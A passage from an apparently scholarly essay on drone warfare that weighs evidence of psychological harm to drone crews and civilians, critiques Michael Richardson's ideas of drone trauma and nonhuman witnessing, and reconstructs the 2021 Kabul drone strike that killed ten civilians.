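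Drones can cause this harm without a strike, even when the crew has no intention of striking. Truthout's *I saw pieces of bodies* similarly notes that casualty figures for Afghanistan leave out the experience of thinking someone may be spying on you in your home. But Edney-Browne asked people directly about drones, which may have led them to blame drones for distress that had several causes. People who had fled to Greece may also have had worse experiences than those who stayed.

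Research from other countries has similar strengths and weaknesses. E-International Relations' *The Human Cost of Remote Warfare in Yemen* uses interviews with 49 people, most of them from Marib, to argue that any measure of harm should include mental health, schooling and livelihoods as well as deaths. The medical commentary *Gaza: not to act is to act* says surveillance drones were in constant use in Gaza even before the war that began in 2023.

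Abu-Slaih (2026), in *The Sound of Fear*, describes 19 patients in Gaza, aged 15 to 39, whom he treated by phone, video and text message from a clinic in Jordan. All of them intensely feared the buzz of drones, which set off panic attacks. Three of the youngest were afraid to look at the sky. About four in five also feared that their phones might explode, as pagers had in Lebanon in 2024. Because all 19 were in treatment, these results can't show how common such fears are in Gaza as a whole. Abu-Slaih's more important observation is that his patients' fear differed from an ordinary phobia, which is out of proportion to the danger, because drones were killing people around them.

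Ukraine has better population figures, but they do not separate the effects of drones from those of the rest of the war. Three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, 8.6 per cent of Ukrainians had probable PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Shelling, bereavement and displacement could all have contributed. Living under small attack drones also differs from living under a Reaper that circles for hours, since the buzz of a small drone can mean that an explosion is seconds away. Xue and colleagues conclude that evidence about targeted communities "remains limited" and call for measures designed for them. The surveys of crews are therefore much better than the studies of people on the ground, who have suffered most of the deaths and injuries.

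### From sensor to missile

Richardson's 2023 article "Drone Trauma", published in *Media, Culture & Society*, gives a single account of trauma among drone crews and people living under drones. He traces violent mediation through the drone system's sensors, networks, algorithms, interfaces, atmospheres and missiles. His central claim is that trauma is already under way in this system before anyone feels it.

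Networks carry sensor readings to the crew with a delay that Richardson puts at two to six seconds. In six seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 80 metres. Crews in Nevada can allow for a car's steady movement, but if a child runs into the road, they will not see her until seconds later. Algorithms such as SKYNET may also mark a person as suspicious without that person ever finding out.

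Interfaces are the screens and controls through which crews watch and fire, and the discussion of them includes the operators' own distress. Richardson uses "atmospheres" to mean the surroundings that a drone changes by being there. He writes in his earlier essay that drones "move the air around them", and people below hear that movement as a hum. The dread that this hum can cause is a clear case of affect. Much of the harm has already happened by the time a missile strikes.

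The signal delay resembles trauma, but the resemblance does not explain why someone falls ill. A crew sees an event only after it has happened, and literary scholars, following Cathy Caruth, have long described trauma as an experience that a person cannot take in at the time and that returns later. Tom's nightmares came from what he saw, and they would presumably have been the same if the picture had arrived instantly.

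### Whether trauma can begin in a machine

The interviews from Pakistan and Afghanistan support part of Richardson's claim. People felt dread while drones were only watching, so the harm began before any missile was fired. But this is evidence of harm that people already felt. No interview could provide similar evidence for the sensors, networks and algorithms, because people cannot perceive a data link or an algorithm's score.

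Suppose that software flags a man's phone and analysts study him for a month, then lose interest. He never learns of it and sleeps well throughout. A clinician might agree that the analysts had wronged him but would find no trauma. A PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms that last more than a month. Surveillance may start a process that ends in trauma, but the trauma occurs in a person, just as asbestos in a wall may lead to a cancer that begins in someone's lung.

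Richardson could answer that psychiatry keeps revising what it counts as trauma. The 2013 American diagnostic manual recognizes trauma from exposure through electronic media if the exposure is part of a person's work. The media scholar Amit Pinchevski, in *Screen Trauma* (2016), treats psychiatry's acceptance of such cases as a real change in how people understand the effects of media. Clinicians still disagree about how the rule applies to drones. Norrholm and colleagues think it covers crews, while Xue and colleagues write that remote killing often falls outside the definition. One of Norrholm's patients, who had reviewed recordings of drone accidents for years, told her therapist that she couldn't have PTSD because she had only watched videos.

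The rule also helps some people more than others. It expressly covers an analyst who watches a strike on a screen at work, but a family that hears drones every night and never sees a strike would have to persuade a clinician that the hum amounted to a threat of death. The word "post-traumatic" also fits the family badly, because the danger has not passed. Richardson could reasonably say that a definition with these results should not decide what counts as trauma, and that by trauma, as by affect, he means a relation between people and their surroundings.

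That answer works for the family but not for the man who never knew that analysts were watching him. The 2013 change broadened the ways a person can be exposed to an event, but it still required a person who suffers. Richardson's claim is more convincing if it means that sensors, networks and software help cause a trauma that people later feel. Researchers could test part of this claim by comparing villages where drones circled constantly but rarely fired with villages that had suffered strikes but little surveillance. If people in the first group were nearly as unwell as those in the second, that would be strong evidence that surveillance causes much of the harm.

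## How the public learns of a drone strike, and what can count as a witness

Most people who live far from a war hear of a drone strike only if the military announces it, and then in the military's words. They first heard this way about the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It became one of the few strikes for which outsiders could check nearly every official claim.

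### Nineteen days in Kabul

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and American officers expected another attack. U.S. Central Command (2021) later explained its reasoning at a press briefing. In 36 hours officers had received more than 60 threat reports, some of them conflicting, and a white Toyota Corolla kept coming up. As many as six Reapers watched a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there. Drones followed it for eight hours, until Zamairi Ahmadi backed it into the courtyard of his home and a Hellfire missile hit it.

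Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts had gone through the video frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead, and an officer had told the two top commanders in Afghanistan. The public learned of this only when *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) described documents that the New York Times had obtained by suing Central Command. On the day of the strike, a spokesman said that the military had "no indications" of civilian deaths and that large secondary explosions pointed to a bomb in the car, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. A later statement acknowledged that those explosions might have hurt civilians. Three days after the strike,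 General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it "righteous".

The New York Times challenged this account on 10 September in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*. Reporters interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, who said he had spent the day driving people to and from work for an American aid group. Security cameras at the group's office had filmed him filling plastic containers with water from a hose, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped. The reporters mapped his stops and matched them to the ones the military had found suspicious. Experts studied pictures of the courtyard and found no collapsed walls or destroyed plants, and only one dent in the gate, which suggested a single shock wave.

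No single piece of this evidence would have been enough. The relatives had an obvious interest in clearing Ahmadi's name, and the office cameras stopped when staff switched off the generator at the end of the day. But the accounts and the recordings agreed, and on 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike was a mistake. He said his investigators had used some of the newspaper's material.

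| What the drones filmed | What the military took it for | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The building where they first noticed the car | An ISIS-K compound | The home of Ahmadi's boss |
| A bag from that building | Explosives | A laptop |
| Containers going into the boot | Explosives | Most likely water |
| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid cameras | Errands and colleagues' lifts |
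| A man meeting the car at the house | A fellow plotter | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US contractor |
| A fireball after the missile hit | A car bomb | Probably a propane tank |

The intelligence had some value. The next morning, militants fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the boss's house. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Pentagon, told reporters that the mistake was tying sound intelligence to "that house, and that car", according to the defence publication Janes.

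### What the drone footage added

In January 2022 the newspaper's lawsuit forced the release of about 25 minutes of silent video. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* that it came from two Reapers, though Richardson counts three aircraft. One recording is grainy and black and white, apparently from a heat camera. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, it shows a short figure in white standing beside a taller one in black. Later someone opens the car's passenger door. In the clearer recording, children walk along the street outside the walls, and neighbours then throw water on the fire from their roofs. Ninety seconds after the strike, the colour camera turns away and films an ordinary street for five minutes.

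The Pentagon had already admitted the mistake before the video was released, but the video let the public judge the excuse. Said maintained that the children were "100 percent not obvious" in it, and the blurred overhead footage shows what he meant. But he also said that two children were visible nine seconds before launch. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* asks why, after two decades of criticism for killing children, the strike team had nobody trained to look for them. That seems a better question than whether the children were obvious, because a crew learns little from seeing no children if its camera cannot reliably distinguish a child from an adult.

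### Four lines of inquiry

In "How to witness a drone strike", Richardson uses the Kabul strike to ask what the public would need to know to witness a strike properly. He proposes four lines of inquiry and thinks the press usually manages only the first.

The first, lived experience, covers what a strike does to people and places. Ahmadi's brother Romal ran into the courtyard and found his 16-year-old nephew dead from shrapnel wounds. Reporters in the city could hear this from him the next day. Richardson points out that survivors in Pakistan and Yemen have given many similar accounts, but far fewer people heard them. He writes that speaking does not guarantee that anyone will listen. He also counts damage to land and animals as lived experience, and quotes a Pakistani survivor who said that the stones around one site had turned black.

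The second, violent mediation, describes the table above well, since a man's errands became a "package", an "erratic route" and then a threat. But the public record does not support Richardson's claim that random forest analysis led to the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet on Said's review, is based on 29 interviews, 22 of them with people directly involved. It does not mention an algorithm, and attributes the strike to how people interpreted intelligence and the car's movements, along with confirmation bias and poor communication.

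McKenzie's account also fits Richardson's claim badly. He said the military chose the car because it stopped at a building already under watch, and that there was no time to study anyone's "pattern of life", the long record of habits that a system like SKYNET depends on. Most of the 60-odd threat reports came from intercepted signals, and software may have helped to sort them. Outsiders cannot rule that out, because the full review is secret, as is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). Still, all the public evidence suggests that people expected a bomb and kept interpreting what they saw as signs of one.

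Richardson's third line is infrastructure, by which he means satellites, cables and bases, and also the laws and procedures that permit a strike. He faults the Times for leaving most of this in the background. When the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, by contrast, journalists argued at length about legality, because he was a general of another state. Two facts about the infrastructure behind the Kabul strike explain more about why the children died than the video alone does. The CIA had its own drone over the house, and its analysts saw signs of children just before impact, but they sat apart from the strike team and their warning came too late. The team was also working under self-defence rules, which required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, while many other strikes require "near certainty".

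Richardson uses "aesthetics" to mean how people or devices sense something and make sense of it, which has little to do with beauty. When a missile explodes, its heat overwhelms an infrared camera, which can register only a white blaze. For Richardson, the sensor erases the dead a second time. This metaphor describes a real gap in the record, and investigators have found other ways to fill such gaps.

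### Seeing through the weapon

Roger Stahl's argument that strike footage puts viewers behind the weapon fits much of what governments release. Since September 2025 the US government has posted short aerial videos of its strikes on boats that it says were carrying drugs. The clip Donald Trump posted of the first strike shows a boat exploding, as the attackers saw it. It leaves out the part hardest to defend, a later strike that killed two survivors, which the Washington Post revealed that November. Viewers learn nothing from it about who was on board.

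The Kabul video came from the same kind of camera, but the public saw it after learning the names and ages of the dead. People who know that the figure by the car is probably one of Ahmadi's relatives see the video differently from the crew. So how people see a strike depends on who picks the clip and what viewers already know, as well as on the camera's position.

In an earlier chapter, Richardson described drone vision as both intimate and uncanny. The Kabul footage fits that description because it shows a family's last minutes at home, silently, partly in infrared, and from an angle no neighbour had. Viewers may not experience it that way, however. Stahl and Richardson both reach their conclusions by interpreting images, and an experiment could test those conclusions. Researchers could show some people a strike from the air and others its aftermath from the ground, tell half of each group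 who died, and ask everyone whether the strike was justified.

More footage may not help much. After Soleimani's death, a clip that supposedly showed the Reaper's view of the attack turned out to come from a video game. Adelman (2020), in *The Limits of Recognition*, doubts the broader hope that drone killing would stop if crews or voters could see the victims as human. She starts from a line of clothing that hides body heat from drones. Its designer assumes that looking human from the air endangers a person, whereas activists assume that it protects them. She also discusses *Not a Bug Splat*, a giant portrait of a child that artists laid out in a Pakistani field for drone crews to see.

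Adelman partly relies on a high rate of PTSD among operators, but the surveys of crews do not support that claim. The Kabul strike supports her argument better. Analysts recognised within hours that children had died, but this did not change what the Pentagon told the public. Evidence that the military did not control forced the Pentagon to admit the deaths.

### A database, a model and photographs

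Few strikes get as much attention as the Kabul strike did. Airwars, the British group that records civilian harm, tries to cover the rest. Its researchers collect local news reports and social media posts about each incident, assess them, and publish the result in a standard form, often with the names and pictures that residents posted. Richardson sees this as a rival infrastructure that lets people far away see a single death alongside thousands of others. He also raises the complaint that such projects extract material from survivors for others to use.

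He says that the database holds over 60,000 incidents of civilian harm, citing only the group's website, without a date. The figure should be treated with caution because a running total on a website could count incidents, air strikes or deaths, and one incident can involve many deaths.

Forensic Architecture, a London research agency, works on one strike at a time. In 2012 a missile hit a house in Miranshah, in North Waziristan, and someone smuggled out phone video of the damaged room. The agency matched the building to satellite images, then built a computer model of the room and marked every shrapnel hole on its walls. The researchers traced the fragments' paths backwards to estimate where in mid-air the missile had exploded after coming through the roof. Some patches of wall had no holes, and the researchers inferred that people's bodies had probably stopped the fragments there.

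This is strong evidence about an explosion but weaker evidence about people, because furniture can also stop shrapnel. The work is also slow, and in his essay on drone testimony, Richardson concedes that nobody could do it for the thousands of strikes governments carry out.

Noor Behram, a photographer from Waziristan, went to strike sites and photographed bodies, broken houses and survivors holding pieces of the missiles that had hit them. His pictures show faces, which a database entry or a plotted shrapnel path can't, but they can't establish who fired or why. Activists in Syria used their own drone to film the ruins of Aleppo. Richardson takes this as a sign that the view from above need not belong to the attacker, and he writes that people can turn civilian drones into "witnessing apparatuses". The Aleppo video shows the extent of the destruction better than a photograph from the street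 can, but the residents are as hard to make out as in a military feed.

### Who or what testifies

Madiha Tahir, a scholar and film-maker who has interviewed bereaved families in Waziristan, objects to the growing interest in walls, fragments and sensors as witnesses. She complains that everything is said to testify except the bereaved.

Two writers Richardson draws on give material things a large role in witnessing. Susan Schuppli, an artist and researcher, uses "material witness" for objects and machines that "archive their complex interactions with the world", leaving traces that investigators can later decode. Joseph Pugliese, a cultural theorist, describes testimony as an assembly of many materials that together establish what happened. He writes about an attack on a Yemeni village after which people often could not tell the remains of animals, children and adults apart. In both accounts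 a person still has to put the traces together and make the case, so a reader could accept either account and still call the traces evidence rather than witnesses.

In his book, Richardson lists the blood-soaked ground, the drone and the phone-snooping software at Uruzgan as possible witnesses, and refuses to treat them as mere evidence for a human expert to interpret. He argues that human witnesses can no longer cope by themselves with wars on this scale, or with the data and ecological crises that accompany them. He calls an algorithm that flags someone as a threat a "witness-perpetrator", because it both registers the person and helps to kill them. *Review of Michael Richardson's Nonhuman Witnessing*, a favourable notice in the journal ASAP/J, stresses that he builds no ethics into the idea, so a witness of this kind can serve a massacre as easily as a trial.

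Richardson can answer part of Tahir's objection. His article says that bereaved families deserve far more serious attention than they get, and his first line of inquiry begins with them. On this view, the camera and the scarred wall are witnesses in addition to the survivors, not in place of them. But attention is limited, and the Kabul strike suggests that Tahir has a point about whom officials believe. Within days, Al Jazeera and others reported ten civilian deaths, while the military still gave lower figures. The relatives were right, but the Pentagon agreed with them only after security video, a map and blast experts supported their account. By January 2023, according to Khan, no surviving relative had received any money from the US government.

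The ASAP/J reviewer admires the book's range but asks where any witness can "stake its claim" when people trust courts, science and the news less than they did. The reviewer answers that the ambiguity is productive, but this does little to help a family trying to get a government to concede a fact. In Kabul the claim held because several independent sources agreed and a court could order the release of records.

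### Witnessing and recording

Richardson declines to draw a firm line between witnessing and recording. This is a problem for his account because he distinguishes witnessing from seeing by the responsibility that witnessing creates. The camera at Ahmadi's office recorded a man filling water containers, but the duty to tell others fell on the people who later watched the recording and knew what the military had said about those containers.

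A recording could be said to become a witness when it places someone under an obligation. The office video would then have been an ordinary recording at half past two and become a witness after the missile struck. This keeps the link with responsibility, but it makes the recording's status depend entirely on what people do and know, as the status of evidence also does. The alternative is to count every trace as a witness. Richardson leans towards this view when he writes that ruined flesh, scarred rock and shattered plants are "already witnessing in the instant of explosion". The dent in Ahmadi's gate would then be a witness even if no one ever looked at it, and it would be hard to name anything at the scene that didn't count as one.

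Richardson himself grants that an algorithm does not witness in the sense of knowing or experiencing anything, and that demanding speech from a drone "might be an anthropomorphising step too far". His practical proposal is more persuasive than his vocabulary. He wants the drone system's inputs, processes and outputs made public so that people can contest them in court, and he wants whatever stays secret to be openly marked as missing. In the Kabul case, this would mean asking for the rest of the eight hours of video, the CIA's recording, and an explanation of why the colour camera turned away. A lawyer could ask for all of this as evidence without calling the drone a witness, but someone who thinks of it as one may be quicker to ask what it could have recorded and who has withheld the recording.

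Calling sensors and software "perpetrators" carries a greater risk, because it makes each officer's share of the blame look smaller. Richardson insists that nonhuman witnessing must not let people escape responsibility, but the Pentagon was already spreading the blame across many people. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that Said found no crime and no criminal negligence, only "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". In December, Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the military's decision to hold no one accountable for the ten deaths.
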